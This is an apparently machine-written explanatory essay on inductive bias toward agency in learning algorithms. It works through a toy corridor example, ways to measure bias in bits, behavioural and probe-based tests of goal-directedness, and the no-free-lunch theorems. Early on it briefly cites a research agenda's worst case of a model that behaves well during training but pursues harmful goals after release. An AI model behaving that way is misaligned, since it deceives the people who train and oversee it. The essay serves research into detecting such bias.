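# What it means for a learning algorithm to have an inductive bias toward agency

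## Inductive bias, and what a bias toward agency would be

A learning algorithm takes examples and produces a model, which is a rule that gives an output for every input, including inputs not in the examples. Many rules fit all the examples but differ on other inputs, and the algorithm ends up with one of them. Inductive bias is whatever, other than the examples, leads the algorithm to one of these rules rather than another.

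A rule is agentic if it selects actions by their expected effect on a goal. A chess program that works out where each move leads and plays the one most likely to win follows an agentic rule, while a program that always pushes its leftmost pawn does not. A learning algorithm with an inductive bias toward agency would tend to learn agentic rules when other rules fit the examples just as well.

AI safety researchers care about this because training examples cover only a small part of what an AI system will meet in use. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a worst case in which inductive bias favours a model that behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals after release. The agenda also lists questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work, including how to detect that a training run has produced an internal process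 with its own objective.

### Learners and the solutions they reach

A learner is the whole procedure that turns a dataset D and a random seed into a trained model. For a neural network, which computes its output using many adjustable numbers called weights, the procedure includes the layout of the network, the starting weights and the method of adjusting them. The seed fixes the random choices in the procedure, so different seeds can produce different models from the same D. A learner therefore gives each possible result a probability, written P(solution | D, learner).

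This way of speaking has precedents. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defines a learning algorithm as a function from a dataset to an estimate of the true input-output rule or, more generally, to a probability distribution over such rules. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated this distribution for real networks. They typically trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 copies of a network on the same data, each from fresh random weights, stopped each run once the network made no training errors, and counted how often each function turned up. A function here is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, however the network computes it. No one can list a network's output on every possible image, so they counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set, even though the two could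 still differ on other images.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses the same estimate, the fraction of random runs that end in a given function, but averages it over several training sets so that the result describes the algorithm rather than its response to one dataset.

Inductive bias concerns the choice among fitting solutions, which are trained models that do equally well on the training data, whatever they do elsewhere. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) reports the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, in which a bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another, apart from "strict consistency with the instances". In their example, a learner sees two objects on a table, a small blue cube that stays put and a small red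 sphere that rolls off. "Blue things are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations. A small blue sphere would distinguish the two rules, but until one appears, only the learner's bias can decide between colour and shape.

Mitchell (1997) defined a learner's inductive bias as any minimal set of assumptions B such that B, the training data and the description of a new input together entail the learner's output for that input. If B contains "shape alone decides", the learner's classification of the blue sphere follows by deduction. Nobody knows how to write out such a B for a large neural network, and current usage is looser. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. The probability P(solution | D,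 learner) quantifies this looser idea without requiring anyone to state the assumptions.

A learner with no inductive bias is possible but useless. It could store its examples and refuse to answer about anything else. Every learner that does answer about new cases has some bias, a point that *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) connects with the view of learning algorithms as purely data-driven. The open question is what that bias favors.

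### A corridor with a lamp

A small example shows what a bias toward agency involves. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A lamp stands in one cell and a walker in another, and the walker can move left or right. The model receives the two positions and outputs a move. In training, the lamp is always in cell 5, the walker starts in one of the other cells, and the correct move is always "right".

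The rules "always go right" and "go toward the lamp" both fit all four examples. They give different answers when the lamp is to the walker's left. With the lamp in cell 1 and the walker in cell 3, the first rule gives "right" and the second gives "left".

Many other functions also fit the training data. There are 20 combinations of positions, excluding those where the walker already stands at the lamp. Training covers four of them. Each of the remaining 16 allows two possible moves, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions fit the data perfectly. Most of them mix lefts and rights in no recognizable pattern. "Always go right" and "toward the lamp" agree on six of the 16 untrained combinations and disagree on the other ten.

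"Toward the lamp" is a function, and a network could compute it by more than one mechanism, or internal procedure for getting from input to output. It might store a table with 20 entries. It might make a single comparison, outputting "right" if the lamp's number is larger than the walker's and "left" otherwise. Or it might simulate each move. With the walker in cell 3 and the lamp in cell 1, it would work out that "right" leads to cell 4, three cells from the lamp, and that "left" leads to cell 2, one cell from the lamp. It would then output "left" because that move leaves the shorter distance. Only the simulation is planning in the strict sense, because it is the only mechanism that represents the consequences of each action and compares them with a goal.

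All three mechanisms give the same move in all 20 combinations, so we can't tell them apart by watching the walker in this corridor. Adding a sixth cell would distinguish the table, which has no entry for it, but the comparison and the simulation would still give the same moves. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes the general point that a system that stores an action for every input can act as if it had learned a causal model of its environment, but can only interpolate naively from its entries when it faces unfamiliar data or a new type of goal.

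The four examples fill only four of the table's entries, so something in the learner has to determine the other 16. If it filled them by coin flips, all 16 would point toward the lamp about once in 65,536 attempts. A network that reliably learned the lamp-following table from these examples would therefore already have a strong inductive bias, even if it contained nothing we would call planning.

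### Where the bias comes from

Five factors shape which solution a neural network reaches. The first four belong to the learner.

A network's architecture consists of its units and the connections between them. It limits the functions that the weights can produce and makes some easier to learn than others. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, so what it learns about a shape in one corner also applies to the rest of the image.

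Training starts from the initial weights, which are usually small random numbers but can also come from earlier training. Bencomo and colleagues cite a case in which prepared initial weights let a network learn new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 when it started from random weights.

The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights step by step to reduce the training error. Stochastic gradient descent, the best-known one, uses a few examples at a time to estimate which small change would reduce the error most. When many settings of the weights fit the data, the optimizer's path determines which one it reaches.

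Regularization is any added pressure that makes some fitting solutions costlier than others, such as a penalty on large weights.

The data distribution is the range of situations that the examples cover and how often each occurs. In the corridor, the examples cover four walker positions, and the lamp never moves.

Gordon and desJardins divide biases into representational ones, which fix the set of candidate solutions, and procedural ones, which fix the order in which the learner searches that set. They add that the two may reinforce or oppose each other. A neural network's architecture partly determines both the set and the search order, and even a network with a single unit shows how large its effect can be.

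The unit multiplies the lamp's cell number by a weight *a* and the walker's by a weight *b*, adds a constant *c*, and outputs "right" if the total is above zero and "left" otherwise. All three start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the logistic loss, the usual error measure for two-way choices. Every training answer is "right" and every input is positive, so each update raises *a*, *b* and *c*. All three end up positive, so the total is positive for every pair of positions, and the network has learned "always go right".

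If a fixed step in front subtracts the walker's number from the lamp's and passes on only the difference, the unit computes *d* × (lamp − walker) + *c*. In training the difference is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each update raises *d* by at least as much as *c*, and by more whenever the difference exceeds 1. *d* therefore ends up larger than *c*. When the lamp is one cell to the left, the total is *c* − *d*, which is negative, so the output is "left". The total is even lower when the lamp is further left. Because of the added subtraction, this network learns "toward the lamp" from the same four examples, zero starting weights and optimizer as before. It does no planning and only compares two positions.

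In larger networks, an effect can rarely be attributed so cleanly to one cause. Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models of four architectures on three kinds of task to see whether well-chosen initial weights could cancel the effect of architecture. In one task, the networks learned a concept such as "red and striped" from five labelled images. After 200 steps of ordinary training from random weights, average accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 71.7% depending on the architecture. When the initial weights came from earlier training on similar tasks, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so the gap between architectures shrank by more than half. But the earlier training also tuned the size and direction of the later training steps, so the change cannot be attributed to the initial weights alone.

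The data distribution differs from the other four factors because it is a condition under which a learner shows its bias. Suppose that training had also placed the lamp in cell 1, with "left" as the correct move. "Always go right" would then fail on the training data. If the learner produced a lamp-follower, this would be partly because the data had ruled out a rival, so it would be a mistake to count the result as evidence about the learner's bias. That is why Mitchell's definition sets aside consistency with the examples, and why P(solution | D, learner) conditions on D. The same learner may be biased toward agentic solutions given one dataset and against them given another.

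Some use the term more broadly. Gordon and desJardins deliberately widen Mitchell's definition to include consistency with the examples, and UK AISI lists the curriculum (the choice and ordering of training material) among the sources of inductive bias. The broader usage suits someone who is building a system and wants to know everything they can change to affect the outcome, but only the strict usage suits the question of whether a learner would favour agency when the data leave the matter open.

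Developers often train a network on one dataset and then continue training it on another. If the learner is only the second stage, the first dataset's influence on the initial weights counts as inductive bias, but if the learner is the whole sequence, both datasets belong to D. Either choice is legitimate, but it needs to be made in advance because it changes which claims the same experiment supports.

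### Measuring the bias in bits

A bias is always a bias relative to something. Let A be a criterion that a solution must meet to count as agentic, and consider only runs that fit the training data. If a learner produces a solution meeting A with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). Let the baseline be another learner, or a reference distribution over fitting solutions, with odds of its own. The learner has an inductive bias toward agency, relative to A and to that baseline, when its odds are higher than the baseline's. The size of the bias is

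bias in bits = log₂ (odds under the learner ÷ odds under the baseline).

Each bit doubles the odds. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means a bias away from agency.

Suppose a researcher trains a small network on the four corridor examples with 100 seeds, using a penalty on large weights, and 80 of the resulting models move toward the lamp in all 20 combinations. Without the penalty, 50 of 100 do. The odds are 4 (80 to 20) with the penalty and 1 (50 to 50) without it, so the ratio is 4 and the bias is 2 bits.

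Those figures are invented, but they give an idea of how many runs a real study would need. With 100 seeds on each side, the usual 95% confidence interval around 2 bits is about 1.1 to 2.9. With ten seeds on each side and the same proportions, it is about −0.9 to 4.9, which is compatible with no bias. If all 100 seeds gave lamp-followers, the estimated odds would be infinite and the researcher could report only a lower limit.

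The choice of baseline can matter more than the number of seeds. If the baseline is a uniform draw from the 65,536 fitting functions instead of the unpenalized network, the baseline odds for "toward the lamp" fall to 1 in 65,535, and the same 80 runs show a bias of 18 bits. If the baseline is a third learner that produced lamp-followers in 95 of 100 runs, the bias is about −2.2 bits.

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence in real tasks in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*. They measured how much inductive bias a task requires as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model drawn at random from a stated distribution reaches a given test error. The drawn models were meant to fit the training data already, so the measure counts what a learner must supply beyond the data. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, required 2,568 bits when they drew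 from a broad family of smooth functions and 37.6 bits when they drew from trained neural networks. Balancing a pendulum upright required 29 bits and 1 bit, respectively.

An event with a probability of 2 to the power −2,568 never appears in a sample, so Boopathy and colleagues fitted a curve to the test errors they observed and extrapolated along its tail. Their largest numbers therefore depend on the curve's shape. Counting seeds avoids this extrapolation as long as both outcomes occur often enough to count. Boopathy and colleagues also measure accuracy on new inputs, which is different from agency. For example, in a world where lamps are always on the right, the rule "always go right" would be as accurate as any lamp-follower.

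The choice of criterion can also reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose that inspecting the weights of the 80 lamp-followers shows that 8 simulate each move and 72 only compare positions, while 25 of the 50 lamp-followers in the baseline simulate. By the behavioural criterion, the bias is still 2 bits toward agency. By a criterion that requires planning, the odds are 8 to 92 against 25 to 75, and the bias is about 1.9 bits away from agency. A learner can make goal-seeking behaviour more common and planning rarer because a prior over functions (the probability that a learner gives each function before it sees data) and a prior over mechanisms are separate quantities.

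### What a claim of bias has to name

People who discuss learned agency often switch between three claims of different strength. "The network can represent this solution" is a claim about expressivity, meaning that some setting of the weights computes the solution. The single unit without the subtraction step can represent "toward the lamp", with *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0, but training from zero weights on the four examples never gets there. "The learner sometimes learns it" means that at least some seeds end in the solution. This is a weak claim, since, as UK AISI notes, training runs with identical architectures can converge to qualitatively different solutions. "The learner prefers it" is the claim of inductive bias, and it requires comparing the odds of the solution under the learner with its odds under a baseline. A learner may favour a solution that appears in 5% of runs, if the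 baseline produces it in 1%, and may disfavour one that appears in 90% of runs, if the baseline produces it even more often.

A complete claim of preference has five parts.

| Part | In the worked case |
|---|---|
| Learner | The small network, random initial weights, gradient descent, a penalty on large weights |
| Data | Four examples, lamp always in cell 5 |
| Criterion | Moves toward the lamp in all 20 combinations |
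| Baseline | The same network and training without the penalty |
| Function or mechanism | Function only |

The criterion for agency is the part most open to dispute. Even "always go right" looks goal-directed to an observer who takes the goal to be the right-hand end of the corridor. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that behavioural definitions, without further qualification, make any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. For example, a walker that cannot move would count as directed toward the lamp, because it does as well as it can at reaching it. Two researchers could agree on every run and every output in an experiment and still report opposite biases if only one of them counted that walker as an agent.

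## Tests for whether a learned solution is agentic

Several researchers have tried to replace the observer's judgement about agency with a calculation. Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground. But for a program that plays Go well, assuming that it wants to win is a much simpler way to predict its moves than describing its weights. The tests below measure how much assuming a goal helps predict a system's behaviour.

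### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two classes of description. A device description gives the output for each input directly, as a table does. An agent description specifies a goal from which the output can be derived.

Each device description *d* receives a prior weight, and the weighted average of the probabilities that these descriptions give to the observed actions is

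M_device = Σ weight(*d*) × P(actions | inputs, *d*).

For each goal, the observer works out the best action in every situation and supposes that the agent takes it except for an occasional error. Averaging over goals and error rates gives M_agent in the same way. If both classes start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device).

To try this in the corridor, suppose the device class contains every table of 20 moves, all equally likely, and the agent class contains two goals, seeking the lamp and avoiding it, each with weight 1/2 and no errors. We watch six moves, each from a different combination of positions, with the lamp sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and every move goes toward the lamp. A random table produces these moves with probability 1/64 and the agent class with probability 1/2, so the probability of "agent"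 is 32/33, or about 0.97.

Suppose the lamp was on the right all six times, and all six moves were to the right. The calculation above would still give 32/33, but an observer might reasonably want to include "always right" among the devices. If "always right" and "always left" each get a quarter of the device weight, the device class predicts the six moves with probability 1/4 + 1/128 = 33/128, and the probability of "agent" falls to 64/97, or about 0.66. Further moves to the right cannot raise it above two thirds, because "always right" predicts all of them too.

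Even a moving lamp doesn't settle whether the walker is an agent, because the rule "go right if the lamp's number is larger, otherwise left" is also a device description. If that rule gets half the device weight and the random tables get the other half, the probability of "agent" after six moves toward a moving lamp drops to 64/129, just under one half, although the walker's behavior is the same. Orseau and colleagues give the thermostat as an example of this tie, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. By contrast, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of network weights, so the agent description is far shorter. The test can therefore return "agent" for a network that does no planning.

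Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Device descriptions could use only the kind of cell ahead and the previous move, and each of the four agent goals was to reach a different balloon. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
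|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing target midway, agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, agents may not switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
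| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (0.92) |

The method classifies the path with a change of target as "agent" or "device" depending on whether the agent class allows goals to switch. It also can't choose anything outside these two classes. On the random walk, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either class, but the method still assigns "device" a probability of 0.92.

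One way to try to avoid hand-picked classes is to count every computer program as a device and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Orseau and colleagues point out that this class includes a program that turns any goal into actions, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that program's fixed length. If the weights also penalize long computations, everything may look like an agent, because the penalty counts the computation used for planning in devices but not in agents. They suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily, but someone still has to choose how heavy the penalty should be.

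### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device class and compare a goal with random choice. They start with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Since a system can pursue a goal skilfully or clumsily, they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach and take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. The score depends on whichever of these reference policies best predicts the actual behaviour:

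MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average under π of Σ [log π′(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions)].

Here π is the policy under test, π′ ranges over the reference policies, and the sum runs over decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best reference policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a coin flip is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. The researchers accept this because MEG measures how unlikely the outcome is to be an accident, and they note that a change of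 sign would separate seeking from avoiding.

In the corridor, let utility be +1 for a move toward the lamp and −1 for a move away. Averaged over all 20 combinations, "toward the lamp" scores 0.69. "Always go right" scores 0, because it moves toward the lamp in only ten of them. On the four training examples, both score 0.69, and they would also tie on any other behavioural measure.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. The result depends heavily on the class. The score for "always go right" rises from 0 to 0.69 over the 20 combinations once the class includes a preference for higher-numbered cells. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy reaches the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring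 a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

The MEG score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a grid where a policy had to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff, widening the goal from one square to three cut the optimal policy's score for that goal from 37.8 to 16.8. The score fell because more policies would have reached the wider goal by luck, even though the policy was still optimal. MEG measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, so a higher score alone doesn't show that one system pursues its goal more persistently than another.

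### Comparing policies made from rewards with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from two ways of generating policies. One draws a policy uniformly at random. The other draws a random reward for every possible step in an environment and then finds a policy that earns close to the most reward. Their measure is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) ÷ P(π | random policy).

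They estimate it with a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies of each kind. If the classifier gives a probability *c* that a policy came from random rewards, then G = *c* / (1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.8 gives G = 4. In another version, nearly all the rewards are close to zero, which should favour policies that look many steps ahead.

G is informative only in an environment with some structure. Suppose every combination of positions in the corridor has its own random reward for each move, and the walker cares only about the next reward. Either move is then equally likely to be better in each combination, so all 2²⁰ tables are equally likely, and G is 1 for both lamp-seeking and gibberish. Xu and Rivera found nearly the same result in environments with random transitions, where 10,000 random reward functions led to a roughly uniform spread of optimal policies and the most common policy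 appeared only one to three times. In more structured environments, their classifier could distinguish the two kinds of policy, and the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state.

Xu and Rivera also tested classifiers on a game in which a taxi delivers a passenger. The classifiers should have given higher scores to policies that used tree search, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one, than to the trained policies they were built from, but they did not. Scores rose when Xu and Rivera took trained policies and randomly replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place. They call these results inconclusive. A classifier that gives lower scores for staying still may be detecting a by-product of reward-seeking in some environments rather than the pursuit of a goal.

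Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the error either on one random token (a word or piece of a word) or on all tokens. A classifier that read the models' activations, the numbers passed between their layers, also correctly ranked models trained on a second set of problems by how sparse their training signal had been. The experiment rests on the assumption that sparse training makes a model more goal-directed, which the ranking does not test.

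### Low ability and absent goals

A system can fail to reach a goal because it doesn't pursue it or because it lacks the ability. A walker that seeks the lamp but sees only two cells in each direction has to guess when the lamp is farther away. It sees the lamp in 14 of the 20 combinations and guesses correctly in half of the other six, so it moves toward the lamp 17 times out of 20 on average. Its MEG is 0.27 instead of 0.69, even though it does as well as its eyesight allows.

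As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a system's abilities separately and comparing its behaviour with the best that those abilities permit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead estimate what the model believes about its surroundings and judge its actions against those beliefs.

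In one test, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, was given a text map of a grid and asked to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floor to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did so 100% of the time on open floor and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

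Objects that looked like goals did influence the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

Next they trained a probe, a small network that reads information from another network's activations, to identify the contents of each cell. It was right about 70% of the time, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two steps off. Arghal and colleagues used these guesses to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using, then worked out the optimal moves on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many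 errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map, since there are only four to choose from and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the model's moves also fit the decoded maps less well (82.5%) than the real grids (about 87%).

Arghal and colleagues used a second probe to predict the model's upcoming moves. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced all layers at once, at the tokens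 describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the choices. The experiment gives some evidence of internal maps and plans, but it does not show that the representations found by the probes guide the model's moves.

### One behaviour, several goals

Even a complete record of behaviour does not determine a goal. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. A walker that goes toward the lamp in all 20 combinations could have a competent planner and a reward for approaching the lamp. It could equally have a planner that always picks the worst action and a reward for moving away. Or its planner could ignore the reward and always move toward the lamp, in which case the reward could be zero everywhere.

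*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. In the corridor example, the pair with the worst-action planner differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs, so it is barely more complicated. The pair with no reward only has to specify the behaviour. Any program for the sensible pair can generate that behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour alone is at most a small constant longer than the shortest program for the sensible pair, and may be shorter.

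The measures above avoid this result by assuming a particular planner. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually picks the best action, while MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves each level of success. MacDermott and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it, because it allows planners that do better or worse than chance. Once the planner is fixed, the data can favour one goal over another, but they cannot confirm that the system contains such a planner.

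Changing the situation gives more information than watching for longer. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a long-standing test from animal psychology in which a researcher moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. A rat that soon stops going to the old place shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there has only a habit. The equivalent test in the corridor is to move the lamp to cell 1.

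*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the further problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and each goal would predict different behavior in some other maze. The paper also argues that looking inside a network may not avoid the problem, because networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two classification tasks, and a probe did no better than chance at identifying the task from the raw weights. This result is only limited evidence against probes, because Arghal and colleagues and Xu and Rivera use activations rather than weights, and sorting points into two classes is a poor proxy for having a goal. The paper accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable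 settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize these objections in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice by the observer, and that these four choices together make up a frame. The observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person holding it. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can count as having the goal of 20°, unless some rule excludes goals of that sort. A fixed rule from inputs to actions counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if adapting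 means changing the rule.

How we describe the network with the fixed subtraction step, from the first section, depends on where we draw the boundary between the network and its senses, even though its weights and behaviour stay the same. If the step is part of the network, the network locates the lamp and moves toward it, but if the step is part of the senses, the network receives a signed number and outputs its sign.

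Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. If they are right, a learner is biased toward agents only relative to a frame. Researchers can still measure that bias by applying the same frame to the learner and its baseline. Others can then use that frame to check the result, even if they think it defines agency poorly.

### Criteria for a claim about bias

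A researcher can use an agent-device comparison as a criterion if they fix the two classes, their weights and a cut-off before training starts. They can use MEG if they also name the outcome that utility may depend on. Both methods then support a claim about which functions a learner is biased toward, provided that the test includes situations outside the training data. Neither method shows whether a network plans, as the Go example illustrates. A claim about planning needs evidence from inside the network, including interventions that change its behaviour. Later sections cover such evidence.

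Classifiers like Xu and Rivera's need more care because they learn from policies produced by particular training procedures. Xu and Rivera worried that theirs might measure how much training a policy had received instead of its goal-directedness. In a comparison of two learners, such a classifier could respond to other traces the learners leave in their models, which would then look like a difference in agency. Differences in ability need a similar check, since a learner whose models detect the lamp more accurately will score higher on most behavioural tests even if its models are no more inclined to seek it.

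The result can depend on how strict the criterion is. Of the 65,536 functions that fit the four corridor examples, exactly one moves toward the lamp in all 20 combinations. If a solution may miss two combinations, 137 functions qualify. If it only has to move toward the lamp more often than away, 50,643 qualify, or 77%. The invented learner described earlier produced 80 lamp-followers in 100 runs. If its other 20 models always go right, its bias relative to a uniform draw from the fitting functions is 18 bits by the strict criterion but 0.23 bits by the loosest of these three, because most of the fitting functions also meet that one. If a solution counts as agentic whenever some utility function over its own moves would reward what it does, all 65,536 functions qualify. Every learner and every baseline then produces an agent every time, so no experiment could reveal a bias in either direction.

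## What the no-free-lunch theorems allow and forbid

Every learner that makes predictions about new cases has some bias. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that we cannot show one bias to be better than another in general without assuming something about the problems the learner will face. Computer scientists call this and related results the no-free-lunch theorems. They limit what anyone can claim about the benefits of a bias toward agency, but they don't settle whether a given learner has one.

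### The theorem, proved on the corridor

Suppose there are finitely many inputs and finitely many possible answers. The target is the rule that gives the correct answer for every input. A learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest, and its off-training-set error is the share of those guesses that are wrong. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version of Wolpert's theorem. If every target is equally likely, then for every learner and every set of training inputs,

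expected off-training-set error = (number of possible answers − 1) ÷ number of possible answers.

With two possible answers the expected error is 1/2, the same as for coin flips.

In the corridor, the inputs are the 20 combinations of positions, and 65,536 targets agree with the four training examples. In each of the 16 untrained combinations, the correct move is "right" for half of these targets and "left" for the other half. Whichever move a trained model gives there, it is correct for 32,768 targets. Averaged over all 65,536 targets, any learner's model is therefore correct in 8 of the 16 untrained combinations.

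The calculation doesn't depend on the model's moves, so "toward the lamp", "always go right" and a table of gibberish all average 8 correct answers. Any two of them also outscore each other equally often. For example, the lamp-follower gets more answers right than "always go right" for 24,704 targets, fewer for another 24,704, and the same number for the remaining 16,128.

The theorem doesn't count accuracy on the training inputs. If we counted all 20 combinations and averaged over every possible target, a learner that fit its four examples would get 12 right and one that ignored them would get 10. In realistic problems, though, almost every input is new. With 40 yes-or-no features, a million examples cover less than a millionth of the possible inputs.

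The theorem also requires an error measure that counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a wrong move to the right loses three points and a wrong move to the left loses one. Averaged over the 65,536 targets, "always go right" then loses 24 points on the untrained combinations and "toward the lamp" loses 14. But a model that goes left in all 16 loses only 8, so the lamp-follower beats "always go right" only because it goes left more often. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that learners' uniform averages also differ under squared error. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, considers the theorem's condition on error measures arguably too strong. Relaxing it can favour cautious answers or mistakes with smaller penalties, but it gives no reason to favour goals.

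### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem averages over targets and does not restrict what a learner produces. A learner that produced the lamp-follower with every seed would be extremely biased toward it and would still average 8 out of 16. Giving the possible true rules equal weight does not make a learner's possible outputs equally likely. It is easy to assume otherwise because the same 65,536 functions are the possible true rules in the theorem and, when drawn from uniformly, can serve as the baseline for measuring a learner's bias.

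The theorem also applies only to functions, not to the mechanisms that compute them. The table, the comparison and the simulation all compute "toward the lamp", so they get the same score against every target. A learner could strongly favour the simulation, which plans, over the other two without changing its score. Even a proof that following the lamp helps would therefore not show whether planning helps. The theorem doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of which goal to attribute to behaviour we already know.

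What the theorem does rule out is the claim that a preference for goal-directed rules improves accuracy whatever the problem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert expresses a learner's expected performance as a sum over targets. Simplified to a deterministic learner in the corridor, it is

expected score = Σ P(target | training data) × score(learner, target).

Performance depends on how well the learner's scores match the probabilities that describe the world. Anyone who claims that a preference for agency helps therefore has to make a claim about those probabilities.

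### A world with two possible rules

Suppose the person who set up the corridor had one of two rules in mind. The correct rule is "toward the lamp" with probability *q* and "always go right" otherwise. Both rules fit the four examples, so seeing the examples does not change *q*. A model that follows the correct rule gets all 16 untrained combinations right, and a model that follows the other rule gets only the six on which the two agree. The expected scores are

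lamp-follower: 16*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 10*q*

"always go right": 6*q* + 16(1 − *q*) = 16 − 10*q*.

The expected value is 11 for both models at *q* = 1/2. At *q* = 0.9 it is 15 for the lamp-follower and 7 for the other model, and at *q* = 0.1 these figures swap.

Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to favour one learner over another. This world is far from uniform for every value of *q*, since it contains only two of the 65,536 targets, but the lamp-follower still does worse whenever *q* is below 1/2. If we average over all values of *q* from 0 to 1 with equal weight, the expected result is again 11 for both models. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) emphasizes the general point that, loosely speaking, as many distributions over targets favour one learner as favour the other.

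In some highly structured worlds, no learner has an advantage. Lattimore and Hutter mention that non-uniform distributions with this property exist, and we can build one in the corridor. Suppose the true rule is equally likely to be "toward the lamp" or "toward the lamp if it is in cell 5, otherwise away from it". The two rules give opposite answers in all 16 untrained combinations, so every learner averages 8 correct answers, even though both rules are about the lamp.

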